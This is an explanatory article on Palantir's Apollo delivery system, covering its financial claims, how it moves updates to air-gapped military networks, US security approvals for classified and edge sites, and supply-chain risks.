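# Palantir Apollo: delivering software updates to classified and battlefield networks

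## Isolated military networks and the delivery system Palantir disclosed in 2020

Palantir Technologies, an American software company founded in 2003, uses Palantir Apollo to install, update, monitor and withdraw its software wherever that software runs. These places include commercial cloud regions, companies' own data centres, classified military networks with no internet connection, ships that have poor contact with the shore for months at a time, and laptops in military vehicles. Each separately managed place is called an environment, and Apollo is designed to keep hundreds of them up to date without a team of engineers at every one.

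Apollo delivers several Palantir products. Gotham, released in 2008, is software for defence and intelligence agencies, built at first to help analysts find patterns in large collections of reports and intercepted signals. Foundry, released in 2016, brings an organisation's scattered data together so its staff can use it. AIP, the Artificial Intelligence Platform, which Palantir began deploying in 2023, connects other companies' large language models to a customer's data and operations. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir built for the US military, combines sensor and intelligence data and supports targeting and command decisions.

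Most companies that run their products in the cloud practise continuous delivery, which means releasing small changes often, through a largely automated process, instead of one big release every few months. A small change is easier to test, and if it breaks something, the engineers know roughly where to look. This process depends on a network connection, which lets engineers send out a new version from their office, see error reports within minutes, and restore the old version if necessary.

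An air-gapped network is deliberately kept disconnected from the internet and from any less secure network, so nobody at the software company can log in from outside to install a fix or read an error message. New files have to enter by whatever transfer method the network's owner permits, which can mean a disc that somebody checks and carries in by hand. Usually an official with authority over the network must also approve the change. These steps take longer at some sites than at others, so one site may be running last week's version while another runs a version from the spring. Whoever prepares the next update then needs to know what each site has, because a new component may work with last week's database but fail with the older one. Stationing engineers at each site and updating rarely would reduce these problems, but it is expensive and leaves known security flaws open between updates.

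### The system in the 2020 filing

Palantir publicly described how it delivers software to isolated networks in its *Registration Statement on Form S-1* (2020), which it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 25 August 2020, before listing its shares on the New York Stock Exchange. The description refers to a "continuous delivery system" without using the name Apollo, but the two are clearly the same. In the S-1, Palantir wrote that its software works on oil rigs and submarines and on disconnected laptops in Humvees. About six months later, Palantir repeated that sentence in its *Form 10-K* for 2020 (the annual report required of US-listed companies), with a new opening that credits "Apollo, our continuous delivery platform".

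Palantir said the system manages all the installations, "hundreds of distinct runtime environments", by forwarding configuration changes (new settings for software already in place), software updates (new code) and upgrade tasks to each one. Palantir did not define an upgrade task, but it is presumably a job an installation must do to move between versions, such as converting stored data to a new format. The system replaced manual upgrades, which Palantir called time-consuming and error-prone.

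Palantir's 2020 disclosure covers disconnected sites in a single sentence, which names three techniques. The company automates the packaging of software, so that engineers do not have to assemble each site's delivery by hand. It also tracks each customer's upgrade history and minimizes the data transferred in each upgrade. Although Palantir did not say so, the history can help keep transfers small, because a sender that knows exactly which versions a site has received can leave out everything that has not changed. A smaller package is quicker to move by disc or over a poor link.

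The passage does not cover how a package crosses the boundary of a classified network, who approves it, or how Palantir learns whether the installation worked. Palantir's later technical documentation describes much of the mechanism in terms of hubs (central servers), plans (proposed changes) and bundles (the packages that cross a boundary).

Palantir reported that upgrades across all installations rose from an average of 20,000 a week in the second quarter of 2019 to more than 41,000 a week in the second quarter of 2020. It is not clear what counts as one upgrade. Even if "hundreds" of environments means just short of a thousand, 41,000 upgrades a week comes to more than 40 for each, so an upgrade can hardly be a new release of all of Gotham or Foundry. It is more likely an update to one component in one place. In the filing's summary, the figure is the number of upgrades that Palantir's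 engineers "can manage", which sounds like capacity, but in the description of the technology it is the number that the system manages today. Palantir also did not separate upgrades to air-gapped networks from those to the cloud, where upgrades are far easier.

The average time to install the software and begin work with a customer also fell more than five-fold in the same twelve months, to 14 days, which puts the earlier average above 70 days. Palantir wrote that some customers could be up and running in six hours. The 14-day average, too, covers all kinds of customer, and better delivery was probably not the only cause of the drop. Palantir had also written ready-made connections to the business systems that many large organisations use, and it reported that customers could map their data and start building applications in as few as 4 days, down from as many as 45.

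### The business case

Investors had reason to care about how Palantir delivered updates. Palantir wrote that most Gotham customers require air-gapped or on-premises installation, and its government revenue rose 76% in the first half of 2020, to $257.7 million, while commercial revenue rose 27%. Each new isolated site also commits Palantir to years of updates, because it sells software for customers' own machines as a subscription that includes maintenance. Palantir accounts for the software and maintenance as one obligation, on the grounds that the software would lose its usefulness without critical updates.

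Slow installation also costs Palantir money. The company wins many customers by running pilots at little or no charge. In 2019, customers at this stage brought in $0.6 million, and Palantir lost $65.4 million serving and selling to them.

Cloud companies keep the cost of updates down through multi-tenancy, in which many customers share one running copy of the software and one update reaches them all. An isolated customer is single-tenant, with its own copy. Palantir told investors that its delivery system could update isolated sites, and software on customers' own machines, about as fast as installations in the cloud. It said this gave it the economics of a shared cloud even with disconnected customers, which it believed its rivals could not achieve at scale. It wrote that a small group of engineers maintained almost all installations and delivered new features and security patches to all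 of them at effectively the same time. Palantir did not give the size of the group in that passage, or the usual delay between a release and its arrival on a classified network.

The financial results only partly support this. Palantir measures its efficiency by contribution margin, the percentage of revenue left after subtracting the cost of revenue and the cost of sales and marketing, both excluding stock-based compensation. The margin rose from 17% in the first half of 2019 to 48% in the first half of 2020. Palantir attributed its improved results mainly to a large fall in the time and number of engineers needed to install, deploy and manage its software. Elsewhere in the filing, it gave a longer list of causes for the rising margin, in which growth in existing accounts and more efficient selling came before deployment infrastructure.

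The accounts show which costs changed. Cost of revenue includes cloud hosting bills and pay for the staff who operate and maintain customers' installations, so savings from cheaper updating should be clearest there.

| Share of revenue, excluding pay in shares | First half of 2019 | First half of 2020 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of revenue | 28.5% | 22.2% | −6.3 |
| Sales and marketing | 54.9% | 29.7% | −25.3 |
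| Contribution margin | 16.5% | 48.1% | +31.6 |

So about four-fifths of the gain came from sales and marketing. Some of that could be the effect of faster installation, because Palantir counts the staff who run pilots under this heading. But travel spending under the same heading fell by $19.1 million because of the pandemic and a company-wide effort to travel less. That saving alone equals about four points of margin, though Palantir itself thought lower travel and office spending had not materially affected the margin. Total revenue also grew by 49%, and fast growth reduces costs as a share of revenue.

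Better evidence for Palantir's claim is that cost of revenue, excluding stock-based compensation, grew by only 16% while revenue grew by 49%, which is what one would expect if each installation needed less work. Palantir still spent $18.9 million more on staff in this category, mainly because it had hired more people to support customers, so it needed fewer staff per dollar of revenue but not fewer staff overall. Volume discounts from cloud hosting companies also helped limit costs. And 2019 was a weak year to compare with. Gross margin excluding stock-based compensation fell from 76% in 2018 to 71% in 2019, as Palantir spent on staff and infrastructure and moved some customers to the cloud, then rose to 78% in the first half of 2020, two points above its 2018 level.

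The claim about cloud economics compares isolated customers with cloud customers, but none of these margins separates the two. Contribution margin also leaves out research and development, which probably accounted for most of the cost of building the delivery system. The results are consistent with a system that made installations cheaper to run, but they cannot show that a classified network had become as cheap to keep current as a cloud one.

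### Apollo in the later annual reports

Palantir named Apollo in its 10-K for 2020 but still listed only two "principal software platforms", Gotham and Foundry. It described Apollo as the "continuous delivery and product infrastructure platform" that served them, and wrote that it had invested heavily in it. The 10-K repeats the five-fold fall in installation time from the S-1, but presents it as a change from 2019 to 2020, leaves out the 14 days, and replaces the six hours with "mere hours". It also repeats the paragraph on cloud economics for disconnected customers almost word for word, but omits the line about 41,000 upgrades a week that followed it in the S-1.

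*Palantir Q4 2020*, a post on the Motley Fool's investor forum, reproduces a company statement from around January 2021 that Apollo managed more than 150,000 upgrades a week in the fourth quarter of 2020, up from more than 40,000 in the second. The figures are second-hand, and the increase is odd. Upgrades had taken a year to double, then more than tripled in six months. The number of customers rose only from 125 to 139 in those six months, so new customers cannot explain the increase. Either Palantir was sending many more and smaller upgrades to its existing sites, or it had changed what it counted.

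In 2021 Palantir began to offer Apollo as a commercial product that other organisations could use to deliver their own software. In an undated sales brochure from this later period, Palantir wrote that Apollo manages well over 100,000 services for dozens of organisations. This figure counts running pieces of software, not upgrades, so it is not comparable with the weekly upgrade figures.

Palantir's list of principal platforms had grown to four by its annual report for 2024, according to TradingView's summary, *Palantir Technologies Inc SEC 10-K Report*. They were Gotham, Foundry, Apollo and AIP. Palantir's *Form 10-K* for 2025 lists the same four. It describes Apollo as delivering Palantir's own products and managing the infrastructure underneath them, and as letting customers deploy their own software "in virtually any environment". The emphasis has moved from Palantir's costs to what a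 customer can do, and the description no longer includes the comparison with cloud economics. It also omits the weekly count given in the S-1 and states only that Apollo orchestrates upgrades every day.

Apollo's sales are also hard to find. In its business overview, Palantir breaks down its 2025 revenue of $4.5 billion by customer type (54% from government) and geography (74% from the United States), but not by platform. Customers can buy the platforms as a bundle, so a separate figure for Apollo would depend on how Palantir chose to split the price.

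## How Apollo chooses an upgrade and carries it to a disconnected network, 2021 to 2026

At a demonstration day in April 2022, Palantir presented the Apollo features it was selling to other software companies. Palantir wrote in its announcement that Apollo already managed more than 500 separately released microservices (small programs that each do one job within a larger product) in more than 300 environments. For air-gapped networks, the company offered to put a hub inside each network boundary and send in only the software the network needed. It has since published detailed documentation of how this works.

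### How the hub picks a change

A hub is the Apollo server that records what each environment runs and issues instructions to it. The Apollo software inside the environment, called the spoke control plane, carries out those instructions. According to Palantir's *How Apollo works*, programs called agents collect the version, settings and health of every installed component and send this "reported state" to the hub. They also continuously check the hub for new work.

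The hub uses the reported state to work out what it could change. In a white paper, Palantir (2025) described this as comparing the observed state with a target state, and Mair and colleagues (2020) also wrote of a target state in a Palantir patent, *Constraint-based upgrade and deployment*. In its documentation, however, Palantir writes that Apollo has no specific target state. These descriptions differ mostly in wording, because an operator usually assigns a component to a stream of releases without naming a version. The target is in effect the newest release in that stream that can run safely in the environment, and it can change whenever someone publishes a release or upgrades a neighbouring component.

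Each proposed change is a plan, and the conditions attached to it are constraints. The hub sends a plan to an agent only when all its constraints hold. Palantir's *Plans and Constraints* describes the main ones. Developers publish each release with a list of the other products it needs and the versions it accepts. Apollo checks that list and checks that every component relying on the upgraded one will accept the new version. Operators set maintenance windows, the hours when Apollo may make changes, and can set separate windows for changes that interrupt the service. The software files must also be in a store that the environment can reach.

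Apollo also has to account for database migrations, which convert stored data when a new release needs a different format. If only an intermediate release contains the migration, skipping it would leave the database in a format that the newest version cannot use. Palantir wrote in the white paper that developers mark the releases that involve a migration, and Apollo picks an upgrade route that includes the necessary steps.

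If a plan fails, Apollo stops further changes to that component and can restore its previous version. If failures in one environment exceed a set number, Apollo stops changes to the whole environment, since the cause may be system-wide. An operator who needs to act quickly can issue a direct command, which is exempt from the constraints on plans.

### Release channels and recalls

How early an environment gets a new version depends on its release channel, a stream of releases at a given level of testing. A test site might subscribe to a channel that carries every new build, and a command post to one that carries only releases that have already run elsewhere without trouble. Developers set the tests that a release must pass to move between channels, and each environment's operator chooses the channel. Palantir calls this a "pull" model in its *Introduction* to Apollo. Under the more traditional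 "push" model, developers choose which environments receive a release at each stage, so they have to know every environment's needs.

Palantir says Apollo can promote a release to the next channel after a fixed time or after a canary test, in which a few installations run the new version first while Apollo monitors their health. According to Palantir's *Release Channels*, if developers ask for 24 hours of healthy running and the canaries have not reached that after 48 hours, excluding weekends, Apollo usually cancels the promotion, and it cancels any promotion that has lasted more than 30 days.

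Apollo can upgrade a single service using a blue/green upgrade, which starts the new version alongside the old one and gradually moves users' traffic to the new one. Users see no interruption, and errors can show up while the old version is still running.

A recall marks a release as bad. Apollo then stops installing it and starts moving existing installations to another version. Developers can issue a recall, and Apollo issues one automatically when a release fails its health tests. According to Palantir's *Overview* of recalls, an outside program such as a security scanner can trigger one too.

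After a recall, a component stays on the recalled release by default until a newer good one is available, according to Palantir's *Roll-off strategies*. Developers can allow a return to an older version, which is faster but removes any features added since. They can also freeze installations at their current version while they investigate. A replacement that would interrupt the service normally also waits for a maintenance window.

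### An invented example on a connected network

Suppose a base runs version 1.0 of a mapping service and version 2.9 of a search service. On a Wednesday, version 1.2 of the mapping service reaches the base's release channel. It needs search 3.0, which is already in the channel, and it cannot read 1.0's database format. Version 1.1 migrates the database to a format that 1.2 can read. Both mapping upgrades interrupt the service, and the base allows interruptions only on Sundays between 02:00 and 06:00.

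If the base is connected, its hub can upgrade search the same Wednesday, because mapping 1.0 works with either version of search and the change causes no interruption. The agent reports the new search version, and the hub then checks the mapping service again. On Sunday at 02:00 the hub issues the plan for 1.1. Once the agent has migrated the database and reported success, the hub issues the plan for 1.2. The base has the new version four days after its release, without anyone having to work out the order of the steps. If 1.2 proves faulty, the hub can go back to 1.1 but not to 1.0, which cannot read the converted data.

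### The same upgrade across an air gap

If the base has no outside connection, it needs its own hub, which Palantir's *Export and Import* calls the target hub. Developers publish their releases to the source hub, which is outside the base. New releases travel from the source hub to the target hub in a bundle, a compressed package that also contains information about them, such as their channels and any recalls.

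The source hub builds bundles according to an export pipeline, a saved set of rules for what to send and how often. Palantir's *Create and modify an export pipeline* recommends incremental bundles for regular use. Each contains only what earlier bundles did not, so the target hub must process them in order.

Operators can further reduce the load by exporting only the releases needed for an upgrade. This "minimal" strategy, described in Palantir's *Data selection rules*, keeps older releases only where dependencies or database formats require them. In our example, the bundle must include mapping 1.1 as well as 1.2 because the database cannot skip the migration, but it can leave out search 2.95, which 3.0 has made redundant.

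The source hub then fetches the container images, which are programs packaged with the files they need to run, and compresses them. It includes the smallest set that will bring the target up to date. If it cannot access the store that holds the images, it sends only the release information, and the customer must deliver the images separately.

Scanners check the bundle's contents for viruses and known security flaws. A problem at this stage can also delay harmless software. If staff hold back an incremental bundle, the next one will not automatically include the safe releases from the held one, according to Palantir's *Bundle security*. Staff can send the missing releases through a separate emergency pipeline.

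The bundle now reaches the disconnected network by whatever method the network's owner has approved. Palantir runs its own service at Impact Level 6, which handles data classified up to Secret. Palantir (2023) wrote that staff in its network operations centre transfer the exported bundle to that service, and Apollo then applies it automatically.

Someone uploads the bundle to the target hub. Apollo compares the new release information with what the hub already holds, reassembles the images and puts them in the local store. Some changes to an environment's settings need a person's approval first. The target hub then issues plans as a connected hub would. It upgrades search, waits for Sunday, migrates the database and installs mapping 1.2.

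The wait is longer, though. Suppose a courier brings a disc every Monday. Version 1.2, released on a Wednesday, arrives five days later, after that week's Sunday window, so the base installs it the following Sunday, eleven days after release. A release waits on average half the interval between transfers before the target hub receives it, and at most the whole interval. Improving how Apollo builds or installs software can't shorten that wait.

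Recalls have the same problem. If engineers find a fault in 1.2 at a connected site on the Tuesday after the disc arrives, they can recall it at once. But the next regular disc doesn't reach the base until the following Monday, the day after the base installs the faulty version. An extra transfer would prevent this if the network's owner allowed one, and it could be small. According to Palantir's *Resource selection*, a bundle that carries recalls and other information without software is typically a few megabytes, while one with software can reach 100 gigabytes or more.

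### What the source hub cannot see

After the transfer, staff at the source hub can still see and edit most of the base's settings. They cannot see its plans or health, which Palantir's *Exporting Environments* says are visible only on the hub to which the environment is connected. This seems to conflict with Palantir's April 2022 announcement, which advertised the ability to "peer into" air-gapped environments from the central hub. Palantir may have meant the settings, or networks whose owners allow some data back out.

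This also limits automatic promotion, because the source hub receives no health reports from the base and so cannot use it as a canary. The evidence that a release is safe comes from other sites, and a fault specific to the base may appear only after installation, where the source hub cannot detect it.

The source hub's record of installed versions can also become wrong, for example if an upgrade never ran. Apollo might then build unnecessarily large bundles or miss a release that the base needs. Palantir's *Target Hub versions* describes how to correct the record by downloading a list of installed components from the target hub and loading it into the source hub. If the target hub is on a classified network, this means moving the list to a less secure network, which normally needs its own security review.

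### Automated transfer through guards

Some networks replace the courier with a cross-domain solution, equipment that inspects data and passes it between networks of different classifications. Everfox makes such equipment, and its *Accelerating Software Adoption through Secure Pathways* (2025) describes a combined product called Palantir Mission Manager. In this product, Apollo bundles a release, and a separate Palantir service scans it and attaches a digital signature. The package then passes through Everfox's equipment. On the other side, the Palantir service verifies the signed information and scans the files again before Apollo unpacks the release.

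This could make transfers much more frequent, because nobody has to carry anything. But Everfox gives no transfer times, and the scans and the owner's rules still apply. One option is a data diode, hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. A diode that carries software into a classified network cannot carry health reports back, so the source hub needs another route for those.

### Palantir's evidence of speed and scale

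Apollo's best-documented test on many networks at once came in December 2021, when researchers disclosed a serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging component. Palantir wrote in its white paper that Apollo had fixed the problem "with a click", with thousands of service upgrades across more than 200 environments, including classified networks, "all within hours". The company did not say how many classified networks were included or when it started counting the hours.

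*Update the software list*, a revision to a public catalogue of products affected by Log4j, includes entries for Palantir dated 19 December 2021 and credited to the US cybersecurity agency CISA. According to the entry for Foundry, Palantir had updated the installations it hosted and those connected to Apollo, but "disconnected customer instances may require manual updates". The fast response therefore did not necessarily reach every isolated site. Both accounts can be true if Palantir's own staff ran the classified networks that it updated within hours, while some customers ran disconnected copies themselves.

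A security notice about a flaw in Gotham the following year provides similar evidence. Vulners' copy of the notice, *PRION:CVE 2022 27891*, states that Palantir had automatically sent the fix to all "Apollo-managed" installations and urges customers to upgrade. That wording suggests that Apollo did not manage some copies of Gotham, although Palantir writes in its documentation that Apollo manages every instance of its product.

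Palantir's *Apollo Overview* (2023), a sales datasheet, gives 3.5 minutes as the time from a developer committing code to that code running successfully in production. In its article on Impact Level 6 the same year, Palantir called 3.5 minutes the average time to patch, update or change a service, which could leave out the earlier steps. Under either definition, the figure cannot be the usual time for a new release to reach an air-gapped site, because somebody has to move a bundle there first. It is also far shorter than a 24-hour canary test, so it probably describes the first production installation of a change, or changes that skip such tests. The datasheet also gives 4.9 minutes as the time to restore a service after a fault, but doesn't specify whether either figure applies to isolated networks.

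Palantir's counts of activity are equally hard to combine:

| Period | What Palantir counted | Reported figure |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2020 | Upgrades | More than 41,000 a week |
| Fourth quarter of 2020 | Upgrades | More than 150,000 a week |
| 2023 | Deployments | More than 90,000 a week |
| 2025 | Entities upgraded | More than 70,000 a day |

The 2025 figure comes to about 490,000 a week. If all the figures measured the same thing, activity fell by 40% between late 2020 and 2023 and then rose more than fivefold. More likely, Palantir changed what it counted. One deployment might upgrade several entities (Apollo's term for installed components that are managed individually), and an "upgrade" in 2020 might have included changes that Palantir did not count as deployments in 2023.

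The number of environments, which is easier to compare, rose from more than 300 in April 2022 to more than 700 in the 2025 white paper. The later figure calls for some caution because each page of the white paper carries the notice "Any data contained herein is notional". The notice probably refers to sample data in the illustrations, since Palantir presents the totals as real. None of the weekly or daily counts separates air-gapped environments from the rest.

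### Can other companies do the same?

In 2020 Palantir said it believed its rivals could not match its cloud-like economics for disconnected customers at scale. Other companies can now move software across an air gap. JFrog, for example, sells Artifactory, a store for software packages. Its *Distribute Release Bundle v2 Versions in an Air Gap Environment* describes how a customer exports a release as a zip archive, copies it to an external drive and imports it into a second Artifactory on the isolated network. This does roughly the same job as transferring an Apollo bundle. But the procedure ends once the files are in the store, and the customer still needs a way to decide which machines install the release, in what order and when.

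Zarf is a free open-source tool that began at the American company Defense Unicorns. It packs container images and installation instructions into one archive and can install the software on a disconnected Kubernetes cluster (a group of servers that runs containers). It can also build a smaller package that leaves out images already in an earlier one, so small transfers are not unique to Apollo. But Zarf is mainly for packaging and installation, and a team with hundreds of sites would need other software to track which version each site runs and coordinate recalls.

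The air-gapped version of Google's Distributed Cloud, which includes a portable appliance for field use, supplies the computers and cloud services at the site and runs without a connection to Google. A customer could run software from many companies on it, but would still have to bring in new versions and decide when to install them.

Unlike these products, Apollo combines the transfer with continuing management of versions, dependencies and recalls across many sites. Another company could assemble something similar from several tools, at a cost that would depend on the number of sites and how much they differed. Palantir's claim was about that cost. Palantir's 700 environments show that Apollo works at scale overall, but the company has not said how many are disconnected or what each costs to keep up to date.

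## Security approval for classified and edge installations, 2019 to 2026

A courier can bring software to an isolated network within days, but nobody may use a new system there until a senior official accepts the security risk of running it. The US government calls this decision an authority to operate (ATO).

In *Outpaced*, a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Carroll (2026) looked for government figures on how long an ATO usually takes and found none. The brief cites a cybersecurity firm's internal survey of 20 projects, in which approval took up to 36 months. More than half of the projects lost time waiting for logins to the websites that hold the forms. Approval for a first installation can therefore take far longer than the transfer.

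Approval can delay later updates too. An ATO can last up to three years, but "significant" changes may need another review, and the rules do not define the word precisely. A team with a new fix may have to either install it and defend the decision afterwards or wait months for the official's staff. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believed software had caused civilian deaths and recalled critical fixes going unused until they could go through the ATO process.

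An Air Force software unit introduced the continuous authorization to operate (ATO) in 2018. The official approves how a team builds, tests and releases software, so each update no longer needs its own approval. This suits software that changes as often as Palantir's. In 2024 the Defense Department published criteria for continuous ATOs in all its branches, including continuous security monitoring. But a team still has to get its first ATO through the slower conventional process, and on an air-gapped network somebody has to do the monitoring from inside, because health reports normally stay there.

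### Impact Levels, provisional authorizations and ATOs

An Impact Level describes how sensitive the data in a cloud service may be. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which sets the military's cloud security rules, uses four levels, numbered 2, 4, 5 and 6. Levels 4 and 5 both cover sensitive unclassified data, but Level 5 (IL5) is for "national security systems", such as those critical to a military mission, and has stricter requirements. Level 6 (IL6) covers classified data up to Secret.

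IL6 is the highest Impact Level, but it does not include Top Secret. DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner SRG* (2025), a guide for organisations that use cloud services, states that missions above Secret must follow other policies. Palantir's 2025 white paper refers to "IL5, IL6, and higher", although there is no higher Impact Level. "Higher" presumably means separate approvals for Top Secret systems. Certain intelligence data also requires a second ATO from an official with authority from the intelligence agencies, in addition to the military's.

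A provisional authorization is DISA's finding that a cloud service meets an Impact Level. DISA lists these services in a catalogue, and anyone hosting classified military data in the cloud must choose one listed at Level 6, according to STIG Viewer's copy of DISA's rule, *The Mission Owners must select and configure a cloud service offering* (2024). Before using a listed service, a unit also needs an ATO, which covers the software and the people and procedures that use it for one mission. A second unit using the same software for a different mission needs its own ATO. Carroll says people commonly mistake a provisional authorization for blanket approval.

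A provisional authorization mainly saves repeated work. Most military systems must meet several hundred security requirements, known as controls. Carroll writes that an application designed for an approved platform, such as Palantir's Foundry, can inherit more than 80% of its controls from that platform. At that rate, a team with 400 controls would have fewer than 80 left to implement and document.

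### Palantir's approvals since 2019

Palantir's authorizations apply to the Palantir Federal Cloud Service (PFCS), which hosts the company's software for government customers. According to Palantir (2022), the service reached IL5 in 2019. It passed FedRAMP, the government-wide scheme for assessing unclassified cloud services, the same year. A military unit could then use Palantir's hosted software for sensitive unclassified work and rely on DISA's assessment of it.

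IL6 authorization followed in October 2022, with a new cloud region for Secret data. Microsoft and Amazon Web Services were the only other companies with this authorization for their clouds. A unit with Secret data could now use the software in Palantir's cloud instead of running it on its own servers, and Palantir's staff would operate and update the software.

In December 2024 Palantir announced that it had reached FedRAMP High, the scheme's strictest standard. This mattered most to civilian agencies with very sensitive unclassified data. It did not apply to units on Secret networks, because FedRAMP does not cover classified systems.

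These approvals still didn't extend to a server room at a headquarters or a computer in a vehicle. In February 2026 Palantir announced that DISA had authorized PFCS Forward, which extends the existing IL5 and IL6 authorizations to on-premises and edge installations, on hardware the customer chooses. The authorization covers Apollo, Gotham, Foundry and AIP, and the infrastructure they run on. Customers receive security documents they can reuse at each site, including a record in eMASS, the military's system for managing these approvals.

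The customer must still obtain an ATO. Palantir says the package removes the need to implement, document and assess the software's security controls separately at every site. The hardware, the building or vehicle, the network connections and the people with access still have to be assessed. Palantir says the package significantly shortens the time to an ATO but gives no figure. It also doesn't explain how a vehicle satisfies DISA's IL6 rule, which requires dedicated infrastructure in facilities approved for classified work. Presumably each unit has to settle that with its own authorizing official.

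Even so, PFCS Forward fills a gap. Carroll found that Congress's reforms had focused on cloud services and largely missed systems with hardware at the edge. The defence law for 2026 requires the military to set deadlines for ATOs, justify delays in writing and let programs appeal against them, but it is too early to tell whether officials will act faster.

### Other companies' software

Palantir also sells other software companies the right to run their products inside its approved environment, through a program called FedStart that it started in 2023. Knightscope, an American maker of security robots, signed a two-year agreement in 2025. SecurityInfoWatch's *Knightscope joins Palantir's FedStart Program to enter U.S. federal marketplace* (2025) reports that Knightscope's software will run on Palantir-managed government cloud servers approved at FedRAMP High and IL5, and that Palantir will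 help the company through the ATO process.

FedStart gives a company an approved environment for running its software. Mission Manager, which combines Apollo with Everfox's transfer equipment, can move commercial, open-source and government-owned software onto classified networks and manage it there. Everfox says the scanning and transfer service works best with software packaged in containers, and that anything else needs custom work. Palantir says PFCS Forward lets companies use both offerings for on-premises and edge installations too.

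In October 2026 Knox Systems, which runs a managed cloud for government software, announced a partnership with Palantir for customers with critical missions "in FedRAMP and IL5 environments" (Knox Systems, 2026). Prior (2026), in *Knox Systems And Palantir (NASDAQ*, reported that the partnership combines Palantir's approved infrastructure with Knox's service for obtaining FedRAMP authorization, which Knox says takes 90 days or less. Neither account mentions IL6, so the partnership does not appear to open a new route to Secret networks. Knox had announced its own IL5 environment in September 2026, with the US Space Force as its sponsor, but did not say that DISA had granted it a provisional authorization.

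### The controls that Apollo supplies

Palantir uses Apollo to produce much of the evidence that assessors ask for. In its 2023 article on IL6, Palantir explained how Apollo helps it meet requirements in six of the twenty control families in the government's catalogue. The other fourteen families depend partly on things that delivery software can't provide, such as guards and locked doors.

Apollo requires a change request for most changes to an environment, according to Palantir's *Change Requests*. The request shows what would change and who must approve it, typically the team that owns the environment or the component. One person's approval can satisfy several requirements. Apollo determines the approvers from written policies, and Palantir's *Required approvers* says administrators can modify these policies. The strength of the check therefore depends on who the administrators are and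 which policies they choose.

A central Palantir operations team called Baseline approves configuration changes to the company's IL6 service, checking that each change will not cause disruption. Apollo records who approved each change and when, so an assessor can examine the decision later. But this is Palantir checking its own work, and it doesn't replace the government official's decision to accept the risk.

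Apollo can also help build a software inventory listing the components in each product. It records where each product runs, too, so engineers who learn of a flaw in a shared component can find every recorded installation that is affected.

Apollo can automatically recall a product when a scanner finds known flaws in its container images. Security staff can set deadlines for fixing flaws based on their severity. Palantir's white paper gives the examples of 24 hours for an emergency and 60 days for a medium-severity flaw. Developers can ask for an exception if they think the scanner is wrong or the flaw can reasonably be left unfixed.

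The 24 hours start when the vendor makes a fix or workaround available, not when someone discovers the flaw. This is fair to developers, who can't install a fix before it exists, but it means that a site could run vulnerable software for months without missing a deadline. Palantir also doesn't say whether the 24 hours end when developers publish a patched release or when the last site has installed it. If it's the latter, a site that receives a disc once a week could meet the deadline only with an emergency transfer.

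### The risk of a single update channel

These approvals encourage many secret networks to accept software from one trusted source, which makes that source a valuable target. In 2020 investigators discovered that attackers had hidden malicious code in updates to Orion, a network management product from the American company SolarWinds. SolarWinds had signed and distributed the updates as usual, and it estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed them. The attackers used this access to break further into a much smaller group that included several US federal agencies.

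Some of the checks described so far would have had difficulty detecting that attack. A signature shows that nobody altered a package after the vendor signed it, but the attackers altered Orion before it was signed. Scanners for known flaws and viruses can miss new malicious code. FireEye, the security company that discovered the attack, reported that the malicious code could stay dormant for up to two weeks, long enough to pass a 24-hour canary test. FedStart and Mission Manager add to the risk by bringing more companies' code in through Palantir's systems.

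Palantir's documentation describes several limits on what a bundle can change when it arrives. The main rules are in Palantir's *Guidelines for exporting and importing data in Apollo* and Palantir's *Change requests on Environment import*:

| Item | What happens at the target hub |
|---|---|
| Hub settings | They cannot travel in a bundle, so local administrators set them |
| Permissions and team membership | They cannot travel either, and at first no team has permissions for an imported environment |
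| Privileged namespaces | They arrive as ordinary ones until someone approves the privilege locally |
| Changes to network security rules | They wait for an authorized person's approval |
| Most other changes to an environment | Apollo approves them automatically |

A namespace is a section of a Kubernetes cluster, and a privileged one gives programs more access to the machine they run on. These rules would stop an attacker who controlled the source hub from making themselves an administrator on a classified network, or from opening its firewall without asking anyone there. Apollo also applies all of a bundle's changes to an environment together or not at all, so a suspicious firewall rule holds back the other changes until someone reviews it.

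The rules offer much less protection against malicious code inside a legitimate product. Apollo installs releases automatically once they reach Palantir's IL6 service, and a compromised release would have the same access to data as the previous version. If it ran in a namespace that local staff had already approved as privileged, it would presumably be privileged too.

An attacker at the source hub could also change many ordinary settings, and Apollo would approve most of the changes automatically. By default, staff on the isolated network can read an imported environment's configuration but not edit it, because edits come from the source hub. They can take control of sensitive settings, but Palantir explains that someone at the source hub has to make the switch. An attacker might also misuse recalls, which travel in bundles too, to move sites from a sound version to an older one with known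 flaws.

The air gap limits the damage. The SolarWinds attackers used the internet to send commands to their code and steal data, which they could not do on a network with no outside connection. Malicious code that needed no instructions could still delete or corrupt records.

### The Army's memo on NGC2

In September 2025 an Army official described what can happen when software arrives faster than anyone can review it. The official was discussing a prototype of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), which connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. The defence company Anduril was building the prototype under a $100 million contract, and its partners were Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller firms.

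Gabriele Chiulli, the Army chief technology officer responsible for authorizing the NGC2 prototype, wrote in an internal memo dated 5 September that the Army should treat it as "very high risk". According to *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, any authorized user could open all applications and data regardless of clearance, and the system did not log what they did. The prototype also hosted outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 flaws still to be assessed. Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* quotes Chiulli's complaint of "a rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight".

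Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that normal development had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir said that "no vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform". Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, said the memo was part of a process that had helped the Army find and reduce the risks. These replies are compatible with the memo. Palantir's statement covered only its own platform, while much of Chiulli's criticism concerned access across the whole prototype and other companies' applications.

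The memo does not appear to have concerned Apollo. Reuters does not mention it, and the reported findings are about access, logging and unreviewed applications, not how updates reached the prototype. The findings still matter for Apollo because a delivery system can install unassessed applications as efficiently as assessed ones unless someone requires an assessment first.

The Army says every NGC2 application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before soldiers use it, and that security teams keep scanning it afterwards (Axios, *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*, 2026). The Army has also kept Anduril in charge. DefenseScoop (2026) reported in July that the Army had chosen the company to lead NGC2's common data layer under a ten-year contract worth up to $20 billion.

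## Apollo's part in fielding Maven and AIP, 2020 to 2026

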